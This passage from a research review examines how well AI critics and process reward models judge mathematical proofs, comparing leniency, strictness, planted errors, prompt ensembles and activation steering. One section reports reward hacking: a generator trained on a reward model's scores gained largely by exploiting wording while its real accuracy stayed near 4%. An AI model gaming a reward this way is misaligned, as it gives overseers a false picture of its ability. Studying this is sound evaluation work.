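Tone and formatting barely affected Opus 4.6, which could have lost at most 1 point to confident wording. The study doesn't report the critics' accuracy on the same pairs before they were rewritten, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the presentation. Citations of invented authorities lowered accuracy much more, but they go beyond style because they offer false evidence for the answer. A warning in the prompt about such citations raised Opus's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%.

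Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, made the opposite change, rewriting good answers with grammar mistakes, slang or non-native phrasing. This isolates the effect of wording on false rejection. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the answers from 1 to 10 with instructions to ignore style. Slang lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. In mathematics, the largest average loss was 0.40 points, and only one of the six combinations of model and rewriting style had a statistically significant effect. But the mathematics was simple and both models gave most answers nearly full marks, so the result may not hold for long proofs.

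Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 critics an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. When wrong answers came without an explanation, the critics accepted 57.6% of them on average. That rose to 70.3% with a plain justification and 71.4% with step-by-step reasoning. A plain justification also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%. Balanced accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.6%, so the explanations made the critics less strict without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

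The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, but the resulting explanations misled critics no more than plain ones did. Generic text that looked like an explanation but didn't address the question made critics slightly stricter, and an explanation of a different question made them much stricter. Critics were misled by arguments that supported the particular answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and caught more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

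A similar effect may occur inside proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that models often write a faulty inference in the middle of a proof but reject the same inference when given it alone.

### Rephrased solutions and process reward models

Process reward models score each step, so researchers can measure how much a change in wording affects the score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed ProcessBench solutions in eight ways, four of which kept the meaning, and compared the scores before and after. GPT-4o wrote and checked the changes, and the team inspected pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change for two models that score solutions from 0 to 1.

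| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different question attached | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A good critic should show almost no change in the first four rows and a large drop in the next three. The scores fell when the content changed, but often by too little. Qwen's score, for example, fell by only about a third of a point when the solution answered a different question. The comparison between Qwen and Skywork is uncertain because the paper's text describes Skywork as much better at noticing a swapped question, while the averages suggest the opposite.

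Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. The table alone doesn't support that, because rewording barely changed the scores. They have stronger evidence from training a generator with a smaller Skywork model's scores as its only reward. The generator's average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641, but fell to 0.472 when the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. So about 43% of the gain depended on wording.

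The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it did not reflect real ability either, since the generator's accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. Wording therefore mattered little in ordinary solutions, but it mattered a great deal once a generator had learned what the critic rewarded.

### Planted and natural errors

*Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on detecting false statements in model output, separates natural errors from synthetic ones. It also describes a middle group, in which the model makes the errors itself but researchers set up conditions that make them more likely. The verbose Lean proofs fall into this middle group.

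When researchers plant an error in a solution, they know where it is and what kind it is without paying experts to find it. They can test a critic or verifier on the same solution with and without the error, which keeps the problem, length and style nearly constant. They can also produce many examples of a rare mistake.

A planted error can be easier to catch than a natural one because it can leave the solution inconsistent. Suppose a solution calculates 17 × 6 = 102 and then 102 + 8 = 110. If a researcher changes only the first result to 112, the next line still begins with 102, and a critic can spot the mismatch without multiplying anything. A generator that made the mistake itself would carry it forward and write 112 + 8 = 120, so the critic would have to redo the multiplication. Planted errors are also a poor test of blind spots that a critic shares with the generator.

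*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared planted errors with a model's own errors in a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The researchers ran each altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new results, so that the answer would match the query. For the kinds of error that a model judge had to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted ones. It withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers, which was barely better than chance because it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unchanged correct answers.

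Natural errors can be easier to find than planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) asked models to find the root cause of faults in data-processing systems. GPT-5's first choice was right for 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones. GPT-5 mini's was right for 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini's for about 10% of both. The real faults came from only ten incidents and were entirely different in kind from the planted ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that planted errors may be better for comparing critics than for estimating how many errors each will miss in practice.

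How many errors a reviewer misses in real papers depends on both how common each kind of error is and how hard it is to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers, spread evenly across categories. All the AI reviewers struggled most with omissions, and every reviewer missed the same seven errors. Nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, so omissions could be a small part of the problem or most of it. The study suggests estimating the real mix by dividing the number of errors found in each category by the catch rate. If reviewers catch 10% of one kind of error and find 5, there are probably about 50. This works only if reviewers catch natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, which is uncertain.

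Training on planted errors may not teach a model to correct its own, even when the two kinds closely match. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on multiplication with planted errors that covered nearly all the errors the models made by themselves, but the models still did not learn to correct their own.

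## University-level proofs and the leading models of mid-2026

Natural errors in university mathematics are hard to collect because only specialists can reliably find them. Kong and colleagues collected them for AdvancedMathBench, which appeared in July 2026. Half of the benchmark tests whether models can write proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. The other half tests critics on 888 model-written proofs that experts analyzed. This half is officially called VerifierBench, but *VerifierBench* (2026) is also the title of an unrelated October study in which models write checking programs, so this section calls the 888 proofs AdvancedMathBench's verification set.

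### Fatal and recoverable errors

The experts recorded the first fatal error in each proof, meaning a mistake that stops the proof from establishing its conclusion. They also recorded any recoverable errors before it, such as a notation slip or a small missing justification, and explained what was wrong.

One problem is to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. The generator looked for curves whose length barely changes under a slight deformation, as any shortest curve's must, and showed that only a circle qualifies. In step 9, it concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. The expert marked this step as a fatal error because the generator had never shown that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other one has a square larger than itself and so cannot be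 the largest.

The expert also marked step 5 as a recoverable error. In that step, the generator defined a direction perpendicular to the curve as pointing one way but used a formula that assumes it points the other way. This changes the sign of the curvature, but the curvature is still constant, so the rest of the argument still holds.

A proof counts as valid only if it has neither kind of error. So a critic that accepts a proof whose only fault is a sign slip, like the one in step 5, has accepted an invalid proof, even though a human reader might also accept it and correct the slip. The false acceptance rates on this set include some such cases, but the counts don't show how many.

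### A lenient critic and a strict one

The critics had no reference solutions. The table compares three of the critics. The rates for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller open model, are estimates from its error counts.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 3.6% | about 62% | about 38% |
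| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 21.1% | about 27% | about 73% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | about 96% | about 4% | about 57% | about 43% |

Opus 4.8 is one of the stronger provers in the benchmark, but as a verifier it accepts nearly every proof, much like the weak critics in Hard2Verify. GPT-5.5 catches about twice as many invalid proofs but also rejects about six times as many valid ones.

GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, or 21.1% of them, which implies that about 450 of the 888 proofs are valid. At that ratio, about 61% of the proofs that Opus accepts are valid, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. About 91% of the proofs that Opus rejects are invalid, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.5. Opus is therefore better for finding proofs that very likely need repair, and GPT-5.5 is better for finding proofs that are more likely to be right.

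Kong and colleagues read GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. The critic often objected when a proof left out a routine step, used an equivalent formulation or chose unusual notation. In one example, a critic rejected a valid argument about stability because it used a standard approximation without rederiving it.

Intern made only 17 false rejections, 5 of them because the proof used a different convention from its own. For example, a critic may reject a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones, though both give the same family.

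### Which errors GPT-5.5 missed

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and Intern accepted 251. The researchers sorted these by the type of error that the critic had missed:

| Missed error | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Error in calculation | 15 | 32 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Missing case or step | 14 | 45 |
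| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Misreading of the problem | 11 | 33 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |

The first four rows are errors of reasoning and the next two are errors of structure. These six rows make up 88% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed and 84% of those Intern missed. Kong and colleagues conclude that critics struggle when they must judge an argument as a whole instead of checking it locally.

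The counts support only part of this conclusion. Calculation errors are local, and GPT-5.5 missed 15 of them. A reference to the wrong earlier step is also local, and it is often harmless because the mathematical statement itself is correct. The table also doesn't give the total number of errors of each type in the set, so it can't show which types are hardest to catch. Unjustified leaps may top the count of missed errors only because generators make so many of them.

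One comparison does suggest that some errors are easier for a model to detect in another model's proof than in its own. GPT-5.5 wrote 94 proofs that failed, and in 27 of them it attempted to prove the wrong conclusion, for instance by trying to refute a true statement. As a critic, it accepted no proofs with this fault, though such proofs may be rare in the verification set.

### How the selection affects the rates

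The researchers kept only proofs that one critic was unsure about. This removed proofs that were obviously wrong or obviously right, so critics probably accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones more often on this set than they would on ordinary work.

The selection also excluded any proof whose error deceived the selecting critic every time, because that critic was sure of its verdict. These errors matter most to anyone who relies on a critic. The set may therefore overstate how often critics miss errors of ordinary difficulty and leave out some of the errors they nearly always miss.

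Model-written critiques may also have influenced the labels, because the annotators could read critiques of each proof while they worked. They were instructed not to trust these critiques by default, but one that praised a doubtful step could still make a tired annotator less likely to question it.

GPT-5.5's rates depended heavily on the sample. It rejected 21.1% of valid proofs in the whole set, 36.8% in a group of 94 proofs that the researchers set aside for testing a trained critic, and 46.7% in a group of 91 proofs of qualifying-exam problems.

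### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can reject an invalid proof without finding the flaw that makes it invalid. If a critic rejects the circle proof only because of the sign in step 5, its verdict is right, but a generator that revises the proof using that critique will correct the sign and leave the fatal gap in step 9.

Kong and colleagues therefore use a second score. A language model compares the critic's objections with the expert's comments and awards credit for each proof as follows:

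- 1 if the verdict is right, the critic found every relevant error and it made no serious false objection
- 0.75 if the critic found the first fatal error but missed smaller ones or added a few unfounded objections
- 0.5 if the critic rejected an invalid proof but missed the first fatal error, or buried it among false objections
- 0 if the verdict is wrong

On average, the critics' credit for invalid proofs was 12.3 points lower than their plain rejection rate. The drop looks modest because a rejection for a completely wrong reason still gets half credit, and a partly right one gets three quarters. A 12.3-point drop therefore means that the critics rejected between 25% and 49% of the invalid proofs with a flawed explanation. They rejected at most 25% while missing the main flaw.

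GPT-5.5 must have lost more than the average. No critic achieved a balanced F1 above 65.1% on the second score. Since GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs, its credit for invalid proofs was at most about 55%, which is at least 17 points below its rejection rate.

A strict critic will get some verdicts right by luck. GPT-5.5 raises baseless objections to 21.1% of valid proofs. Suppose it does so equally often with invalid proofs, whether or not it also sees the real flaw. It would then need to find the real flaw in only about 66% of invalid proofs to reject 73% of them, and baseless objections would account for the other 7 points. By the same calculation, luck accounts for only 2 points of Opus 4.8's rejection rate.

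*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 200 university-level proofs, asking it to judge whether each was valid and to name the first wrong step in any that wasn't. It classified 87.0% of the proofs correctly, but its score fell to 75.0% when an invalid proof counted only if it also named the right step. The difference is 24 proofs that it correctly rejected while naming the wrong step. Some of these rejections may still rest on the real flaw, because a critic can describe a flaw correctly but attach it to a neighboring step.

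*FaithSieve* also describes a way to use Lean, the proof checker, to help the critic locate errors more accurately. A model splits the proof into small transitions, picks out the suspicious ones, and translates each into a statement that Lean can check. A second check compares the translation with the original. The transitions need to be small because a formal proof of a larger one might bypass a mistake. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step was right. The method raised the share of exact answers from 75.0% to 84.5% on the university proofs and from 72.3% to 81.4% on 350 olympiad-style ones.

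Even a technical failure can be recorded as a rejection. *Viva La Vida* (2026) follows a group of models as they search for a proof. In one round, the generator announced a wrong solution, and the critics from Google and OpenAI found real mathematical flaws in it. The request to the third critic, Claude, failed with a technical error, which the system recorded as a rejection. This is a sensible precaution, but it made the record look the same as a unanimous rejection by three critics who had read the proof. Researchers who count such records would overestimate how many errors the third critic catches.

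A critic's explanation also matters in training. Kong and colleagues trained two versions of Intern as critics, rewarding one only for its verdict and the other for its explanation as well. The second version rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most. After further training, and with a proof accepted only if it passed all eight checks, the critic reached a balanced F1 of 82.1%, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same proofs.

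### Do better provers make better critics?

Kong and colleagues compared how well each model writes proofs with how well it checks them on the 31 qualifying-exam problems shared by the proof-writing and verification halves. The checking test used 91 proofs. In the table below, the credit for invalid proofs is the second score, which takes the critic's reasons into account.

| Model | Own proofs judged correct | Valid proofs rejected | Credit for invalid proofs | Balanced F1 |
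|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 62% | 47% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, high setting | 60% | 47% | 60% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 4% | 47% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 32% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 39% | 57% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 18% | 58% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34% | 20% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30% | 8% | 44% | 60% |
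| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 22% | 4% | 34% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 4% | 32% | 49% |

The researchers measured the link with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Proving ability has a rank correlation of 0.784 with credit for invalid proofs but only 0.214 with balanced F1, because better provers also tend to reject more valid proofs. The correlation between proving ability and accepting valid proofs is −0.492.

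The weak overall link between proving ability and balanced F1 comes from the two models at the bottom of the table. Without them, the rank correlation falls to about −0.44, so among the nine strongest entries, better provers tended to have lower balanced F1 as critics. GLM-5.2 proves far fewer theorems than GPT-5.5 but has the highest balanced F1.

The 0.784 is useful, but it is based on 11 entries, two of which are the same model at different settings. The models' own proofs were also judged by a critic model rather than a person. That matters because the proving scores depend on how the researchers set up the proof-writing part of the benchmark. The first version of AdvancedMathBench had 296 proof-writing problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 66.1 on the qualifying-exam problems. The revised version has 245, and GPT-5.5 scores 48.9. The verification set kept its 888 proofs and its top score of 65.1.

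A model can also notice mistakes in a proof without being able to prove the theorem itself. gpt-oss-120b wrote acceptable proofs in only 6% of its attempts, yet it accepted 96% of valid proofs and earned 32% credit on invalid ones. A critic that accepted 96% of proofs at random would have earned at most 4% on the invalid ones.

The contrast between a lenient Claude and a strict GPT also depends on the test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCSAlgBench*, set models 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Three runs of GPT-5.5 voted on each proof, and the researchers then had Opus 4.8 score the same proofs. They tested four ways of organizing the generator's work and counted the theorems with at least one accepted proof in five attempts:

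| Generator's method | Theorems passed by GPT-5.5 | Theorems passed by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 101 | 103 |
| Splitting the theorem into parts | 93 | 96 |
| Discussion with a critic | 84 | 72 |
| Tree search | 96 | 84 |

If Opus were as lenient here as on AdvancedMathBench, it should have passed many more theorems than GPT-5.5, but in two of the four cases it passed fewer. The instructions differed from those for AdvancedMathBench and told both critics to look for false premises and unsupported citations. The totals don't show whether the two critics passed the same proofs. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but that is still compatible with about a quarter of the accepted proofs being wrong.

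Having a different model check a proof from the one that wrote it can matter more than using the strongest critic. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), another benchmark of theorems in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own proofs several times. Its checks were unanimous for 93.4% of the proofs it accepted, so counting them gave little sign of which accepted proofs were wrong. Critiques by a different model were more useful, ranking a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

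### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as critics

Newer models have done well as critics, but mostly on other kinds of work or without expert labels to check their judgments against. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 open conjectures from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried first, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro, each working on the conjectures still open. After each round, a fresh copy of the same model checked the proposed proofs and counterexamples. The copies accepted between 80% and 85% of the results from the first two rounds, but all 17 from GPT-6 Astra Pro.

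GPT-6 Astra Pro's results may be better, or its copy may overlook the same errors. No expert graded the results, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since a critic that rejects 17% of results would pass 17 in a row only about 4% of the time.

The same study points to a fault that a correctness check will miss. Some counterexamples refuted a conjecture only because its wording did not exclude cases such as a one-point graph or a one-element group. The critic was right to accept these as counterexamples to the literal statement, but the mathematicians who made the conjecture probably meant to exclude such cases.

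The October study *VerifierBench* had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra had the highest normalized balanced score, 62.1, followed by Opus 4.8 at 54.0. All 19 models' programs erred towards rejection, rejecting between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong results but accepting only between 21.1% and 70.2% of right ones. Opus 4.8's leniency when reading proofs therefore did not carry over to the programs it wrote.

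*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested critics that look for evidence that an agent has met each requirement of a task. Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly passed 38 requirements and wrongly failed 40, compared with 21 and 44 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 and 39 for Claude Opus 5. The two Claude models were again more lenient than the GPT model, but all three accepted only about 3% to 8% of the unmet requirements. Checking for evidence such as a file or a log is easier than judging whether an argument has a gap.

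### The value of a reference solution

A critic with a reference solution can compare a proof with an argument that works, so it doesn't have to find the key ideas itself. In August, Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap open models do about as well as expensive ones when they have a reference solution. The study used IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 attempts at 30 olympiad-style problems, graded by humans from 0 to 7. Each critic read the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, and a grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

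The table gives the results for 200 of the attempts, 57 of which the human graders had passed. The two error rates follow from the agreement and F1 scores that Grayzel reports.

| Critic | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Agreement with human verdict | Cost of 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 9% | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11% | 21% | 86.0% | $0.70 |
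| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 7% | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 18% | 11% | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25% | 9% | 79.5% | $0.71 |

GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Opus 4.7 and agreed with the human verdict slightly more often. The 2-point difference is within the noise, but the study rules out GPT-OSS-120B being more than 5 points worse. Only Gemma was measurably worse than both expensive models.

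DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected nearly all the flawless physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues gave it without a reference answer, but only 21% of the correct olympiad proofs when it had a reference solution. The tasks and standards also differ, so the reference can't account for the whole gap. Grayzel did not run the same critics without a reference, which would have measured its value directly, and does not claim that the results transfer to reference-free checking. Naik and colleagues found that, without references, cheap critics were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

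The ranking of the cheap critics is also unstable, so the best one on one benchmark may not be the best on the next. On the full 1,000 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B. Grayzel then tested the critics on the 435 expert-graded proofs from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). Gemma moved from last place to first, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 39% of the correct proofs.

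Many of the wrongly accepted proofs were borderline. The critics could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to raise a proof that deserved a 4 or 5 to a pass or lower it to a 1. All three cheap critics passed the same 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, and 32 of these had a human grade of 4 or 5. When GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the 45 without seeing any earlier grades, it agreed with the cheap critics on 10. The human grades may contain errors, since Huang and colleagues found flawed proofs among those this benchmark's graders had passed.

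Judging whether a proof passes or fails is also easier than giving it an exact grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, matching each error to a deduction in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition problems. Two experts graded the 48 solutions from 0 to 7, agreeing exactly on 58% and to within one point on 85%. The researchers tested 20 models with and without the reference solution and marking scheme, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

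## Why critics lean towards accepting, and how a prompt can reverse it

GPT-5.5 rejects too many sound university proofs, but most critics accept too many flawed solutions. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model checked answers to 500 competition problems. It accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. On the same problems, a program that compares answers by fixed rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. The program passes an answer only if it finds a match, whereas a critic usually passes a solution unless it finds a fault, so it accepts flawed solutions that it reads carelessly or doesn't understand.

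### Smaller critics fall behind by accepting flawed proofs

Naik and colleagues measured both kinds of error on three collections of olympiad proofs graded by human experts. Two of their six critics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are leading commercial models, each run with low and with high reasoning. The other four, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, are smaller open models. Each critic judged each proof three times under each of three prompts. In two of the collections, the experts graded proofs from 0 to 7 and the researchers counted only a 7 as correct, so a critic that passed a proof graded 6 made a false acceptance.

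Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning. Nearly all of the gap between the open and commercial models comes from false acceptances. The open models' false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The smaller models were also less consistent, as the share of proofs on which a critic gave the same verdict in all three runs was up to 25 percentage points lower for them. A critic that accepts a flawed proof in one run and rejects it in the next may be able to detect the flaw, so some of its false acceptances may not come from a lack of mathematical ability.

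### How a critic misses an error it could see

Naik and colleagues read critiques in which models had accepted flawed proofs and describe two common patterns. In one, the critic repeats the flawed reasoning and endorses it. In their example, gpt-oss-120B accepted a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. Such a step is easy to miss when it is written in letters. It may seem that a > b and c > d imply a − c > b − d, but 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 would then give 2 > 3.

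Zhou and colleagues found the same behavior in plain arithmetic. A solution to a word problem about bandages simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B, as critic, wrote that the expression equals x + 69 − 25, and hence x + 44. The 69 appears nowhere in the problem and is just the number needed to get x + 44.

In the other pattern, the critic supplies the missing argument itself. Naik and colleagues describe a proof that does not cover all the cases, where gpt-oss-120B made up a justification for the missing part and then accepted the proof. A grader has to judge what the proof contains, although filling gaps helps a reader who wants to understand a theorem.

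The critic caught each of these errors when given a differently worded prompt. For the inequalities, it had to name the premises of every step and check that the conclusion follows from them. For the missing case, it had to repair the proof as an editor and mark it incorrect if it needed any specific change. The critic still completes the argument under this prompt, but now has to report doing so. Naik and colleagues say both patterns are common in all the models, but they did not count them.

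### What a strict prompt costs

The three prompts in the main comparison differ in strictness. One asks for a detailed analysis with little other guidance, and another uses a grading scheme. The strictest, called GIMO, makes the critic go through the proof step by step. Under GIMO, most models' false acceptance rates fell close to zero.

Balanced accuracy fell as well, by as much as 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. That means the sum of its false acceptance and false rejection rates rose by 54.6 points. Since the prompt lowers false acceptance, the false rejection rate must have risen by at least that much. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic working step by step may object to a passage that looks wrong by itself, even though the rest of the proof resolves the problem.

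As with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the physics solutions, a false acceptance rate near zero doesn't show that the models found the real errors. To test that, the researchers needed to know where the errors were.

### Twelve prompts that find 137 of 140 errors

The researchers took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench, one of the three collections. GPT-5 mini used a correct solution and the grading scheme to write a note locating the error in each flawed proof, and the researchers inspected 15 of the 140 notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then wrote and revised prompts for gpt-oss-120B, aiming for a set of prompts that together would expose every error. A prompt counted as exposing an error only if the critic's objection matched the note.

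The search ended with 12 prompts that together caught 137 of the 140 errors, far more than any single prompt did. With the harshest prompt, the critic must assume that a proof is wrong and reject it if any doubt remains. That prompt caught 108 errors. Another prompt has the critic find every stated lemma and try to refute it with a small example. It rejects very few correct proofs but misses many errors, and it disagreed with a strict general prompt on 51% of the problems.

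Naik and colleagues conclude that small models can already find most errors if they get the right prompt. But 137 is an upper limit on what a user could achieve, because a user does not know which of the 12 verdicts to believe. The search also tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. The agent was told to keep the prompts general, but the one about lemmas mentions the sizes of the pieces left when an edge is removed from a star-shaped network, which seems to come from one particular proof. With the same prompts, gpt-oss-20B also detected 137 errors, but Qwen3.5-35B detected only 90. About 85% of the errors each model detected matched the notes.

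The prompts also reject correct proofs, at rates of up to 37.3% for a single prompt on the full collection of 1,000 proofs. Unanimous checking rejects a proof if any of the 12 prompts produces an objection, so its false rejection rate would be at least 37.3%.

### Eight votes out of twelve

In a second search, the agent looked for the prompts and voting rule with the highest balanced accuracy on the same 200 proofs. The researchers then used 400 other proofs to choose among the best candidates. The chosen method runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, and it accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are positive.

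Five objections are therefore enough to reject a proof, so one harsh specialized prompt can't do it alone. The general prompt has the most weight because it runs five times, and a proof that fails all five runs is rejected even if all seven specialized prompts pass it. The prompts are also worded more gently than the first set. The skeptical prompt now asks for real flaws, "not nitpicks", and allows small gaps that a reader can easily fill. Another prompt tells the critic to be lenient about computational details in geometry but strict about missing cases in number theory.

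On ProofBench, the vote raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three runs agreed from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the vote accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. Its false rejection rate was the lowest in the comparison, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning accepted only 5% of flawed proofs, so GPT-5.2 is still the better choice when the main goal is to keep flawed proofs out.

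The critic did better with the mixed set of prompts than with 12 runs of the best single prompt, even when the researchers picked the most favorable voting threshold for the single prompt afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Naik and colleagues explain that if a critic is unsure about a proof, repeating the same prompt gives a vote count near the threshold, while different prompts direct the critic to different parts of the argument.

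### The trade-off curve

Requiring more votes to pass a solution makes the critic stricter, which lowers its false acceptance rate but raises its false rejection rate. The two rates at each vote threshold give one point on the critic's trade-off curve. Changing the threshold only moves the critic along this curve, so lowering both rates takes a more skillful critic.

Signal-detection theory gives a simple model of a critic's lean towards accepting or rejecting. Suppose a critic gives each solution a suspicion score and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for right solutions and 1.5 for wrong ones.

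| Threshold | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 | 2% | 69% | 64% |

The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures skill, and the threshold measures strictness. Both follow from a critic's error rates. If z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p below it, then

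d′ = z(share of wrong solutions rejected) − z(share of right solutions rejected)

By this formula, d′ on the university proofs of AdvancedMathBench is about 1.5 for the lenient Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.4 for the strict GPT-5.5. The two therefore differ mostly in strictness, to the extent that the normal model holds.

The model can also explain GPT-5.2's loss under the strict prompt as a change in threshold rather than skill. A critic with a d′ of 2.5 has a balanced accuracy of 89% at its best threshold. If it became so strict that it rejected three quarters of the correct proofs, its balanced accuracy would fall to about 62%, even with the same d′.

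Whether an instruction to be strict helps depends on how lenient the critic already is. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) had 17 open models grade two computer-science exams, both with a neutral prompt and with an added instruction to be strict. On the machine-learning exam, 15 models graded too generously under the neutral prompt, and the instruction made 7 of the 17 more accurate. On the other exam, some models graded too generously under the neutral prompt and others too harshly, and the instruction improved none of them. Models that were more generous at the start tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.73 between initial bias and change in error.

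### Strictness inside the critic

Zhou and colleagues looked for strictness in a critic's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for every token. Because the model in the bandage critique seemed to have reached its verdict before writing the reasoning for it, they suspected that its leaning was present in the activations at the paragraph break just before it discussed a step.

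To find a direction for strictness in the critic's activations, the researchers collected 500 flawed solutions and had the critic write 16 critiques of each. They kept the solutions for which at least one critique accepted every step and at least one correctly identified the wrong step. For these, they recorded the activations at the paragraph break before the critic discussed the wrong step. They then subtracted the average for the critiques that accepted the step from the average for those that rejected it, which gave the strictness direction. They found a direction for leniency in the same way, from 500 correct solutions.

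While the critic writes a new critique, the researchers add a multiple of one of these directions to the activation at every paragraph break:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here h is the original activation, d the direction and α the strength of the push. The rest of the formula restores the activation to its original length. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the best setting for strictness cut false acceptances by 33.3%, and the best setting for leniency cut false rejections by 56.5%. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36. When pushed towards strictness, the critic redid the bandage sum and gave x + 59 as the correct answer.

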